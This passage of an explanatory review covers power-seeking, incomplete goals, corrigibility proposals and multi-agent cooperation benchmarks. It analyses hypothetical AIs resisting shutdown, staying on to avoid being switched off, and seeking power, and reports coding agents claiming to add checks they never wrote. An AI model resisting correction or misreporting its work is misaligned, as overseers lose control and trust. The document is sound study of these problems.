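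These results show that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict, but the way Harris and Suo assigned rewards makes conflict likely. Each agent's reward depends on both positions, so A's movements change what H can earn. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and the two could pass through each other, neither could affect the other's power, and the correlation would be zero. Real goals fall somewhere between these two cases, and the grid experiments don't show where.

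H is also unusually vulnerable because it never learns to respond to A, while A has fully adapted to H. Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on a handful of examples, and they warn that a correlation can hide the cases that matter most. A and H might agree about nearly every state, but the state A likes best, which a capable A would try to reach, might be the worst one for H.

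### When more for one means less for another

Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, studied agents whose goals conflict completely. In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c, so one player's gain is always somebody else's loss. Stavrianos defined a player's power as the most it could expect to earn, averaged over the goals it might have, while the others keep playing as they do now. For a fixed way of playing σ, he proved that

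power₁(σ) + power₂(σ) + … ≥ c

The two sides are equal only if no player could do better by changing its own play, which is known as a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a waiter hides the last cake in one of two cupboards, and a cook looks in one of them. The cake is worth 10, and she gets it if she finds it; otherwise he does. If he always uses the left cupboard and she always looks in the right, he gets 10 by staying with the left, and she could get 10 by switching to it. Each therefore has a power of 10, for a total of 20, although there is only one cake. If they both choose at random, each can expect 5 and neither can change that by choosing differently, so the total is 10.

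The proof starts from the fact that a player's power can't be less than what the player is getting. What all the players get adds up to c, so their total power is at least c, and it exceeds c only when somebody is missing an opportunity to get more. As the cook and the waiter get better at the game, those opportunities disappear, and eventually neither can gain power unless the other loses some. Stavrianos took this as support for the idea that agents start to fight over resources once they are capable enough.

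The theorem supports that idea only for agents with nothing in common, since it assumes a constant total. Stavrianos suspected that, at the opposite extreme, players with identical rewards would each have as much power as if they could choose everyone's actions. They would also need to coordinate well, which the cook and the waiter fail to do when they habitually use the farther doors.

A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, looked for a measure of alignment that would cover cases between fully shared goals and pure conflict, where most real agents fall. It considered several measures, including the sum of the players' utilities and how closely those utilities vary together, but didn't establish a general link between alignment and the scarcity of power.

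### Allies who don't know they are allies

Agents can also fight when they have the same goal but don't know it. A reader of Harris and Suo's work imagined two agents that want to build exactly the same house but understand little about each other. Each might reason that if it doesn't survive to finish the job, the house may turn out wrong. Each would then gather resources to protect itself, and the two might end up fighting over those resources.

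The authors agreed that this was a good question and that they couldn't answer it with their model. A learns its policy with perfect information about how H behaves, and H learns without considering that a trained A might exist. In the experiments with identical rewards, neither agent had to decide whether to trust the other.

Suppose a cook in the restaurant can leave her knives in a shared drawer or lock them away. If her colleague also wants the restaurant to succeed, sharing is worth 10 to the restaurant. If the colleague means to steal the knives, sharing is worth 0. Locking them away is worth 7 in either case, so the cook should share only if she is more than 70% sure that her colleague is loyal. If two loyal cooks each think there is a 60% chance that the other is loyal, both will lock up their knives, and the restaurant will be worse off than if they had shared.

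Wentworth and Lorell's constraints about being predictable and visible might help here, because a cook can learn to trust a colleague whose work she can see. But one of them has to be open before she knows whether the other will be. A cook who suspects her colleague has reason to hide where she keeps the knives, which makes her colleague suspect her too.

### Adversaries make restraint costly

One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay thought their argument worked well for ordinary tasks but failed completely for law enforcement and warfare. When somebody is trying to make an agent fail, every part of its plan has to withstand interference. The commenter pointed to the destruction of Europe in the world wars and the strain an immune response puts on the body. A bomb that destroys an enemy's factories also destroys whatever is next to them.

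Each of the chef's considerate habits becomes a weakness if a saboteur is in the kitchen. He knows where to find the eggs because she is predictable, learns which dish to ruin because her plans are visible, and can use up the resources she leaves available. The commenter expected an agent in this position to become harder to predict and less trusting, to try to win quickly, and to take resources from elsewhere to replace those it might lose. It would also tend to mistake ordinary inconveniences for deliberate attacks, and so make more enemies.

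How far this goes depends on what the agent wants for the others. Suppose a chef shares a store of flour with another kitchen. If she ruined it, she would lose 3 and the other kitchen would lose 10. If she took it all, she would gain 5 and the other kitchen would still lose 10. The table shows how each action affects her goal.

| What she wants | Ruin the flour | Take the flour |
|---|---|---|
| Both kitchens to do well | −13 | −5 |
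| Her own kitchen to do well | −3 | 5 |
| Her own kitchen to beat the other | 7 | 15 |

A chef who cares only about her own kitchen needs the shared flour, so she has a reason to take it but no reason to ruin it unless she gains from the other kitchen's loss. Convergence therefore gives even a selfish agent some reason to avoid pointless damage to common resources, but no reason to share them. When agents compete, the reason to avoid damage can disappear too.

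Another commenter doubted that adversaries were such a problem, because an agent fighting an enemy would also avoid plans with many side effects, for the same reasons as before. But the chef who wants to beat the other kitchen still counts her own loss of 3 and considers it worthwhile. In a conflict, an agent holds back only when the damage to itself outweighs the damage to its enemy.

One commenter made the more practical reply that AI systems could still do valuable work without facing adversaries, for example in AI alignment research, which few people would try to sabotage. The original critic answered that AI systems could already write a lot about alignment without taking over the world. The critic thought that using them to manage human conflicts was the harder problem, and that nobody could learn to do it well without involving them in real conflicts. Someone else thought people might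 be able to learn enough from the historical record. None of this rescues the general claim, but it suggests that the claim may be adequate for a narrower range of tasks.

The critic also connected adversaries with corrigibility. An agent that reliably achieves its goal in every environment must also achieve it where somebody is trying to shut it down, so it has to stop that person. A corrigible agent must be willing to fail there, which is reasonable when the person shutting it down is its operator. But in a war, an enemy could exploit the same willingness. A designer therefore has to make the agent distinguish its operator from an enemy, and a general respect for other agents' subgoals can't provide that distinction.

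### An agent that needs nobody

Another commenter argued that the reasoning fails once any agent has a decisive advantage, because nobody else's goals can then constrain it.

This is a problem for restraint that depends on what others can do in return. Suppose a chef who wants a prize could gain 2 by keeping a colleague's knives, but would lose 5 later when he refused to lend her his mixer. She returns the knives. But if she buys her own mixer and has no other use for him, she keeps them, even though they are still as useful to him, and for most goals, as they were before.

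One could answer that Wentworth and Lorell's chef would return the knives even if her colleague couldn't retaliate, because the restaurant needs his dishes.

But if she becomes able to cook every dish better and faster than he can, the restaurant no longer needs him to have knives. A shared goal is therefore more robust than a balance of power, but it can also stop protecting people when an agent can do everything without them.

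Tarsney's analysis makes this more troubling, because he thinks convergence predicts the most for an agent close to absolute power. Harris and Suo's maze shows on a small scale how unequal such a relationship can be. A's power hardly depended on where H was when the far-sighted agents could pass through each other. When they could block each other, H's position mattered to A mainly because A could trap H.

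## How precise must the terminal goal be?

A chef who works for the restaurant is considerate because somebody gave her the right goal. Near the end of their essay, Wentworth and Lorell ask whether an AI needs such a goal. They argue that a general-purpose mind has to handle instrumental goals anyway, so it may not need a different kind of goal at the top. They suggest dropping the terminal goal and building an agent that simply avoids obstructing the things most goals require.

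One commenter replied that a designer would still have to specify something, but perhaps much less than people usually assume. It might be enough to specify a broad region of possible goals rather than something close to a single goal.

Others expect even a small error in the goal to lead to a bad outcome. Potham and Harms (2025) warn in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* that an AI with a slightly misaligned goal could come to resist shutdown, deceive its overseers and seek power. Turner (2022) predicts in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that most goals anyone could write down would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world.

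We can express the disagreement in bits. To pick out one goal from a million, a designer needs about 20 bits of information, since 2²⁰ is about a million. If a thousand of those goals are acceptable, she needs only about 10 bits, and she needs none only if all million are acceptable.

### An agent with nothing at the top

Suppose a restaurant buys a robot whose only rule is not to use up plates, counter space or money that others might need. The robot can follow this rule perfectly by doing nothing. If it also gets rewarded for making these resources available, it may wash plates all night, and Harms feared that a more powerful version would fill the universe with batteries and computers. With either rule, the robot won't bake a cake until somebody asks for one. That request then serves as a modest terminal goal, and somebody has to decide whose requests the robot accepts.

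Another commenter pictured goals as points joined by arrows, with each arrow running from a goal to whatever it serves. A terminal goal has no arrow leading out of it, so an agent without terminal goals needs arrows that run in circles. Someone playing a video game might kill monsters to gain experience, and gain experience to get better at killing monsters. The commenter thought that people's loops always lead out to some basic drive, but that a designer might be able to build an artificial mind with only loops. Removing the terminal goal wouldn't make the agent considerate. An agent that wants money to buy ovens, and ovens to make money, has reason to take both from other people.

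A third suggestion was to teach an AI that everything it does serves a higher purpose it can't identify. This is more promising, because an agent that doesn't know what its work is for has reason to spare whatever might matter. But what it spares depends on which purposes it considers possible.

### Cockroaches and squirrels

The commenter who proposed the broad region pointed out that a chef's care for her kitchen does little to keep it liveable for cockroaches. Clean counters help with nearly every dish, but they leave cockroaches with nothing to eat. So a list of generally useful things depends on which goals its author had in mind, and here they were all the goals of people who cook.

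Another commenter described a camping trip on which a friend began playing loud dance music from a speaker in the middle of the night, hundreds of metres from anybody else. The others found it funny, since there was nobody to disturb. The commenter pleaded with him to turn it off, vaguely feeling that they were disturbing the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. Presumably everyone there knew that sleepers like quiet, but they disagreed about whether these animals counted. The commenter concluded that an agent's restraint benefits its neighbours only if the agent also cares about them for some other reason.

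A designer can therefore be imprecise about what people want, whose goals count, or how to weigh those goals, and these mistakes have different consequences. She can often be vague about what people want, just as the restaurant could charge the baker anything from a quarter to two and a half times an egg's true value and still get the right cake. But if the restaurant leaves out the cockroaches when deciding whose goals count, changing the price of eggs won't help them.

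### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how much harm a robot can do when its goal omits some of what a person cares about. In the model, the person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. The person can describe only some of the attributes to the robot, which keeps improving those and ignores the rest.

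The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward the recommendation system only for revenue and engagement. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with a lot of diversity.

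| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | What the system counts | What the designers want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5.8 | 4 | 10 | 19.8 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

At first the system reduces diversity, which is plentiful, to increase revenue and engagement, and the designers are pleased. But it continues after the losses exceed the gains, because its goal doesn't include diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible value.

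How bad that is depends on how low the attribute can go. Suppose a chef wants better cakes, and her deliveries block a taxi driver's street. The driver loses half a point for the first point of cake quality, and twice as much for each further point as for the one before. After two points, their combined gain is half a point. After ten, she has gained 10 points and he has lost 511.5. If he could never lose more than 2 points, the damage would be small, but without a limit on his losses it can grow indefinitely.

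The main theorem makes this general. Let U(s) be the person's utility in state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 hold for the states that are physically possible. The theorem requires that, for every number u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact. Loosely, this means that if the robot changes the world enough in any direction, the result will be either impossible or worse than u. The robot then pushes utility below any level we care to name, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whichever attributes the person leaves out and however the robot goes about its work. If the condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete goal that a robot could pursue forever while utility kept returning to at least some fixed level.

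The theorem supports the pessimists, but it assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the attributes in the goal, so nothing outside the goal is ever useful for achieving it. This excludes the restraint that Wentworth and Lorell describe, where the baker spares her eggs because she needs them, and the chef leaves her colleague his knives because the restaurant needs his dishes. The theorem applies to things the agent no longer needs, such as the oven after the cake is done, or the colleague once the chef can cook everything better herself.

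Leaving something out of a goal is different from giving it the wrong weight. If the chef gave the driver half his proper weight, she would stop improving the cake after two or three points of quality, because the next point would do more harm than good even by her own count. If she gave him a hundredth of his proper weight, she would stop after eight points, and he would have lost 127.5. If she gave him no weight, she would never stop. A designer therefore has a good deal of room for error in the weights, as long as losses become steeper as they grow, but much less in deciding who gets a weight at all.

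Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* lists several cases in which an AI whose goal differs from ours would not come into conflict with us. The AI's favourite outcome may also be ours, even if we would rank the other outcomes differently. Its goal may be a limited task that leaves most of the world's resources alone. Its favourite outcome may be good enough that people wouldn't object, or the AI may expect to lose more by fighting people than it would gain by getting its way. This last case becomes less reliable as the AI grows stronger, because it then has less to lose by fighting. The danger of a slightly wrong goal therefore depends on what the error would lead the agent to do, as well as on how large the error is.

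### What limits and corrections can add

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied how to make an incomplete goal safer. One way is to forbid the robot to change anything its goal doesn't mention. If the website's system must leave diversity and well-being at 8 and 4, it can only balance revenue against engagement. The designers' total then rises from 18 to 18.3 and can't fall below 18. But the system passes up most of the possible improvement, and in practice designers would have to stop it from affecting many things that nobody has listed.

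The designers can also change the goal while the robot is working. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy something valuable for a trivial gain before anyone could stop it. But if the robot wastes nothing and works slowly enough for people to react, the designers can guarantee some improvement by always setting its goal to the attributes that matter most at the moment, until several matter equally.

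Using both methods works best. If the designers can name only two attributes at a time, and the system leaves the others alone, they choose the attribute they would most like to increase and the one they would least mind reducing.

| Round | What the system trades | Designers' total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diversity for revenue | 19.7 |
| 2 | Revenue for engagement | 19.8 |
| 3 | Diversity for well-being | 20 |

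None of the three goals includes more than half of what the designers want, yet together they lead to the best possible result. So the goal at any moment can be very incomplete, but the designers then need a limit on impact that covers things they haven't listed, and a robot that lets them change its goal.

Employers have a similar problem, because no contract covers everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that human workers fill the gaps by considering what their community thinks is wrong, and that AI systems will need to do the same. A robot that knew these norms wouldn't need a separate rule about vases. But norms protect only those a community has decided to protect, and the campers who laughed at the music weren't breaking any norm of their own group.

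### A goal that arrives later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) makes the correction part of the problem. A person knows the true goal, while an assistant has only a set of possible goals and a probability for each. At a random time t, the person tells the assistant the whole goal, and the problem is to decide how the assistant should act until then. The paper compares this to an empty restaurant that has to prepare for customers before it knows what they will order.

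They prove that the assistant's expected reward, scaled by 1 − γ, is

(1 − γ) E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(s_t) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ power(s_t) ]

Here R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over the possible goals, and power means the same as in the map of the pantry and kitchen. The first part is the reward the assistant gets while it waits, and the rest is how well it can expect to do once it knows the goal. Avoiding side effects therefore prepares the assistant for instructions it hasn't received yet.

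The rule is simpler if there is a fixed chance p that the goal arrives at each step. The assistant should then act as if its reward were

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p E[V\*(s)]

and discount later rewards by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. Suppose a robot in the empty restaurant can use its last eggs to bake a cake for the window, which is worth 1 per step on average until somebody orders. Once it knows the order, it can expect to earn 10 if it has baked the cake and 14 if it has kept the eggs. R′ is then (1 − p) + 10p with the cake and 14p with the eggs. The robot should keep the eggs if p is above 1/5, which means that it expects to wait less than five steps on average.

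Turner and colleagues used this idea to evaluate AUP on two of the small grids from its first tests. They ran an agent with the AUP penalty and one without it, and calculated how well each would do if it learned a new goal after ten steps. They repeated this for a thousand random goals.

| | Crate that can get stuck in a corner | Person walking back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random goals on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
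| Average advantage of AUP | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage of AUP | 10.27 | −0.03 |

They weren't sure why the second grid was different. They also tried the goal the designers intended, which penalised the side effect, and its exact opposite. AUP did better by 472 and 495 points on the intended goal, and worse by only 2 and 20 points on the opposite. It had kept both goals achievable without being given either. This result and the SafeLife tests in which AUP used a single auxiliary goal both support the broad-region view for the period before the goal arrives.

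But the model assumes that the person eventually states the goal completely and correctly, so it only postpones the need for precision. The squirrels in the wood will never state a goal, so they benefit only if the person who states one cares about them.

The assistant also can't affect when it hears from the person, but a real agent might be able to avoid hearing from them at all. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises its own power may stop people from correcting it, or wander so far away that they can't reach it.

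### Why an uncertain agent may still refuse to stop

An agent that knows it might have the wrong goal seems to have a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a kitchen robot is baking chocolate cakes when the cook reaches for its off switch. The robot believes the cook knows what the diners want. It concludes that they don't want chocolate and are equally likely to want lemon or carrot.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
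|---|---|
| Bakes a cake that is half lemon and half carrot | 4 |
| Shuts down and lets the cook bake the right cake | 7 |
| Keeps running, watches the cook to learn which cake is right, then bakes it | 10 |

If the robot could only compromise or shut down, it would shut down, even if it were a better baker than the cook. But it does better still by staying on until it has learned what it needs from her. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. If it expects to reach that point, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

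Designers might try to make the robot believe that the cook's behaviour has no connection with what the diners want, so that it expects to learn nothing by watching her. The robot would then have no reason to think she would bake the right cake, so it would settle for the best compromise and resist shutdown just as if it were certain of its goal.

This would do no harm if the robot learned the right goal, since it would then bake what the diners wanted. It is dangerous when the right goal isn't among the possibilities the robot considers. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would welcome people's advice about the colour, but no advice would make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

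Readers of a post called *Simplifying Corrigibility* argued about how serious this is. One compared the agent to a scientist, who can make progress without having the final theory among her current hypotheses, and argued that an agent that understood its candidate goals as rough approximations would welcome better ones. The reply was that goals differ from theories because, if all the agent's candidates are wrong, each one gives it a reason to stop anyone from adding the right one. The scientist's example shows that a set of candidates can grow, but whether an agent will want it to grow depends on how people build the agent.

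The commenter who asked Wentworth whether his proposal relied on uncertainty had a similar problem in mind, and wondered whether multiplying the candidates' utilities instead of averaging them would make an agent more cautious. Wentworth answered that his proposal uses uncertainty very differently, to identify the constraints that many goals share. In the usual scheme, the robot stops because the cook might know something it doesn't, whereas Wentworth's robot keeps the counter clear because nearly every dish needs a counter, which remains true after the robot learns which dish it is making.

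This avoids the problem only if the agent keeps following the constraints once it knows its own goal, and the solitary baker had no reason to. Her designer could make respecting the constraints one of her goals. That returns to Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion of dropping other terminal goals, and again raises the question of whose goals the constraints reflect.

### Goals built to accept correction

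A designer who can't state the right goal might instead give an agent a goal that makes mistakes easy to fix. Potham and Harms propose that an AI's only goal should be to empower a particular person or group, called the principal, to guide, correct and control it. The AI would preserve itself only as something the principal can use, so an order to shut down would override any reason it had to keep running. They leave out every other goal, including human ethics, because another goal could give the AI a reason to resist.

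They also suggest that designers only need to get this goal approximately right, because an AI that roughly wants to be correctable might help its principal find and repair its faults, and so become more correctable over time. This is still a hypothesis, but it makes Harms fairly optimistic about near misses with this goal, though he is pessimistic about them in general.

Several of their examples concern side effects. In one, an AI takes a dictionary off a shelf and puts it back where it was, because leaving it elsewhere might cause trouble that nobody foresaw. In another, the AI finds a refrigerator open. It closes the door and tells the principal, because wrongly closing the door would be easier to undo than wrongly leaving it open. The principal can still warm the food later, but food left in an open refrigerator may spoil. Wentworth and Lorell's chef might do the same for her colleagues,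 but this AI does it to keep its principal in control.

An AI whose only goal is to keep its principal in control would be less helpful to everyone else. If the principal tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank, it fails Potham and Harms's test, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's control. Potham and Harms let the principal decide how much the taxi driver and the squirrels matter, so they want principals to be properly qualified. They also want technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal orders. Those limits would have to come from outside the AI's single goal.

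Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, there had been essentially no experiments on it. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Gillen doubted that an early attempt would make a superintelligent AI behave any better. Harms has since written that conversations with Gillen, Wentworth and others led him to notice flaws, and that parts of the proposal may need a serious update.

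Hudson takes almost the opposite approach and leaves the agent's original goal in place. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to accept changes to its goal, and it can refuse them at no cost. Hudson then replaces the original goal with one that looks only at the current step:

R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ · I(i = accept)

Q(s, a, refuse) is the value of action *a* under the original goal if the agent refuses changes, and *i* is the agent's actual choice. I is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise, and δ is a small bonus. The agent therefore receives what it would have received by refusing, plus δ if it accepts.

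Suppose an agent gains 10 for finishing a job and loses 2 for unplugging its off switch, and somebody is about to tell it to stop. If δ is 0.1, the agent's options have these values.

| | Original goal | Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Work and ignore the request | 10 | 10 |
| Work and obey the request | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch and ignore requests | 8 | 8 |
| Unplug the switch and obey requests | 8 | 8.1 |

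The agent ignores the request under the original goal and obeys it under the new one. It has no reason to give anything up to unplug the switch, because it could have refused the request without losing anything. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value avoiding changes for its own sake. Until somebody changes the goal, the agent also does its job as well as before, as long as its environment doesn't respond differently depending on which goal it has. Hudson reports that agents learned such goals in two gridworld experiments and behaved as intended. The method relies on people ensuring that the agent would lose something by disabling the switch. Otherwise, the agent would be indifferent to disabling it.

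The original goal can therefore be badly wrong and the agent will still let people fix it, but until they do, it takes the same actions as before. A cleaning robot with Hudson's version of its goal breaks the same vases, but lets people correct its goal afterwards. It passes the test that matters most to Soares and colleagues but has none of the considerate habits that interest Wentworth and Lorell.

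Hudson's *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that the willingness to accept changes is the only part of corrigibility that designers can't express as a ranking of outcomes. They can add caution separately, through the agent's ordinary goal, by making it prefer outcomes that are close to the starting state and easy to reverse. On this view, an AI that starts a nuclear war or builds an uncontrollable successor has failed to be cautious, even if it would have let people switch it off.

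The division makes each problem simpler, but the designer must still define caution. The problems with starting-state baselines suggest that staying close to the starting state isn't a good enough definition. One reader asked how a ranking of outcomes could rule out manipulation, since nobody could tell from the state of the universe in a hundred years whether an AI had manipulated someone in 2032. The reply was that nobody yet has the right tools for making an AI's actions reversible and low in impact. If researchers develop them, the AI would need to be cautious only until people gave it a fully aligned goal.

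## Do agents trained on a shared objective avoid getting in each other's way?

If an agent could learn caution through training, designers wouldn't have to define it. Wentworth and Lorell end their essay by suggesting that somebody train a system to work with many copies of itself, or with other systems, on common goals in a fairly general environment, and observe how it behaves. If their restaurant example is a good guide, the system should learn habits like putting the eggs back where its colleagues will look for them.

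Nobody seems to have run a complete test, which would need agents that learn from one shared reward, tasks varied enough that a fixed routine would fail, and a measure of how the agents affect anyone outside the team. Researchers have combined a shared reward with varied tasks in small games and have begun to train teams of language models on shared rewards, but they have mostly measured how well the team does.

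Among language models, the closest example may be *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains every agent in a team on a single collective reward and lets the agents learn their own roles and hierarchy. Most earlier work treated a team reward as too weak a signal for each agent to learn from. If a restaurant has a good night, a cook can't tell whether her cake helped, so designers usually add an estimate of what each agent contributed. Simpler training may be enough, since agents in a game of hide-and-seek learned to divide the labour from a team reward. But dividing the labour only keeps teammates out of each other's way, and is little evidence of how they would treat a bystander.

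### Cooks that learn from copies of themselves

Most experiments on learned teamwork use the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions into pots and carry the finished soup to a hatch. Both get the same points for each soup, so they have the same objective.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. The agents did very well when paired with their copies, but when paired with a computer model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

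The agents had learned habits that only their copies shared. In a competitive game, self-play keeps producing new problems because each copy keeps looking for ways to beat the other. But once two copies find a routine that works in a cooperative game, neither has a reason to try anything else. One Overcooked kitchen has a long counter in the middle, and one agent may learn to carry everything around it clockwise and another anticlockwise. Each agent does fine when paired with its own copy, but the two struggle when paired with each other.

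The usual remedy was to train one agent with a population of partners that had different habits. This helped the agent work with unfamiliar partners, but only in the kitchen where it had trained.

### Many kitchens and one partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchens instead of the partners. They first tested the idea on a small grid, where two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. One pair may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, while another pair learns the reverse. If we match an agent from one pair with an agent from the other, both can head for the same square.

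Jha and colleagues moved the squares and the starting positions at random in every round. Their agents still trained only with themselves, but they scored 0.931 with separately trained partners on a layout they had never seen. An agent that responded perfectly to its partner would have scored 0.955. The agents did less well in a harder version with two pairs of squares, where four different strategies earned points. They scored 0.404, compared with 0.251 for agents trained with a population of partners and 0.083 for ordinary self-play.

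The Overcooked experiments used a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the game's five standard kitchens and places the pots, onions, plates and hatches at random. Each agent trained for three billion steps and never saw the standard kitchens themselves. With unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens, these agents averaged 130.5 points, more than agents that had trained in those kitchens. In a hundred newly generated kitchens, agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen scored zero.

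Jha and colleagues then asked 80 people to play with the agents in the two hardest standard kitchens. The agents trained in many kitchens scored higher than those trained by ordinary self-play or with a population, but lower than agents trained in the same kitchen with a partner that sometimes moved at random. But people found the agents trained in many kitchens more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to play with, and these agents collided with people less often than any others in the comparison.

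Nobody had penalised collisions or told the agents anything about people. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned a general norm of getting out of the way, because it helps in almost any kitchen. The fall in collisions is the best evidence so far for the sort of habit Wentworth and Lorell hoped training would produce, but this explanation for it is still only a hypothesis. An agent that left more of the work to its partner would also collide less, and counting collisions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

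Jha and colleagues observed that adapting to a person can lower the shared score when the person plays badly. A chef who calculated what was best for the restaurant would stop giving way at that point. If these agents really had learned a norm, they followed it out of habit, even when it lowered the score. Designers might want agents to have such a habit, which the solitary baker had no reason to form.

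But training in varied kitchens doesn't remove every arbitrary habit. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues used a game in which two agents must meet at one of two places. Agents trained by the method of Jha and colleagues coped well when the places moved. When they also had a new partner, they did worse, scoring about half as much as agents that had trained with varied partners as well as varied layouts.

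Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety without success, scoring 28 points in the standard kitchens instead of 130. Zhang and colleagues first trained several agents across many kitchens. They saved early, middle and late versions of six of them, then trained a new agent with all these versions as partners. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move.

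In tests with 73 people, this agent scored higher than every alternative, and people said it got in their way less. It also seemed to respond to how skilled its partner was. In a cramped kitchen, for example, one version tended to move away from a partner that was still early in its training. Staying out of a partner's way like this takes some knowledge of that partner as well as a general habit.

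### Teams of language models

Designers usually tell language-model agents their shared goal instead of training them on it. Studies of such teams therefore test how well today's models can act on a shared goal, and are only indirect evidence about what the proposed training would teach.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. With 80 agents, teams of two older Claude models proposed many changes to the shared code: 876 for Sonnet 4.6 and 980 for Opus 4.6. Very few were merged, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

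The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of merging with real work on shared files. Working in separate files is a reasonable way to avoid obstructing colleagues, and Wentworth and Lorell's account depends on plans that divide into nearly independent parts. But an agent that never touches its colleagues' files hasn't had to learn to consider those colleagues. The games were poor in every case, and it made little difference whether the agents formed their own teams, received roles or answered to a chief executive.

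Copies of one model also get in each other's way by making the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work exactly the same name. In another experiment, agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity checked the queue so often that one run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Wentworth and Lorell wanted colleagues to be predictable, and copies are very predictable, but they still need some way to take turns when they all try to use the same resource.

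*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. In each task, the two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible, but the code for them usually overlaps. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other. The pair succeeds only if the combined program passes the tests for both features.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features alone. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell as agents were added, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for teams of embodied agents such as robots, found a smaller decline, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

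The coding agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on communication, yet being able to send messages didn't significantly raise their success rate. It did reduce overlapping edits, especially when an agent sent a plan at the start. Pairs with such a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. But knowing who will edit which lines isn't enough. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly and still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use.

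Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan, then works as if the partner's code won't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises to add a check and reports that it has, but the check is missing |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

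The agents couldn't see each other's copies, so they couldn't check a partner's promise before relying on it. The successful pairs tended to make specific promises, such as exactly which lines each would edit. This supports Wentworth and Lorell's claim that visibility matters among colleagues, but it also suggests that agents may not provide it unprompted.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In most of these groups, agents who knew the deciding facts either didn't mention them or gave way when the others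 preferred the wrong option.

### Can't help or won't help?

A colleague who ruins the soup may be clumsy or may not care about the soup. A shared goal is supposed to motivate consideration, so clumsiness isn't evidence that it has failed to do so.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses very simple games in which both players always receive the same reward, to separate a lack of skill from conflicting goals. In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light as a signal, which doesn't affect the reward, or remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal too, which lowers the reward by 5. The second player then guesses the animal, and the pair gains 10 if the guess is right and loses 10 if it is wrong.

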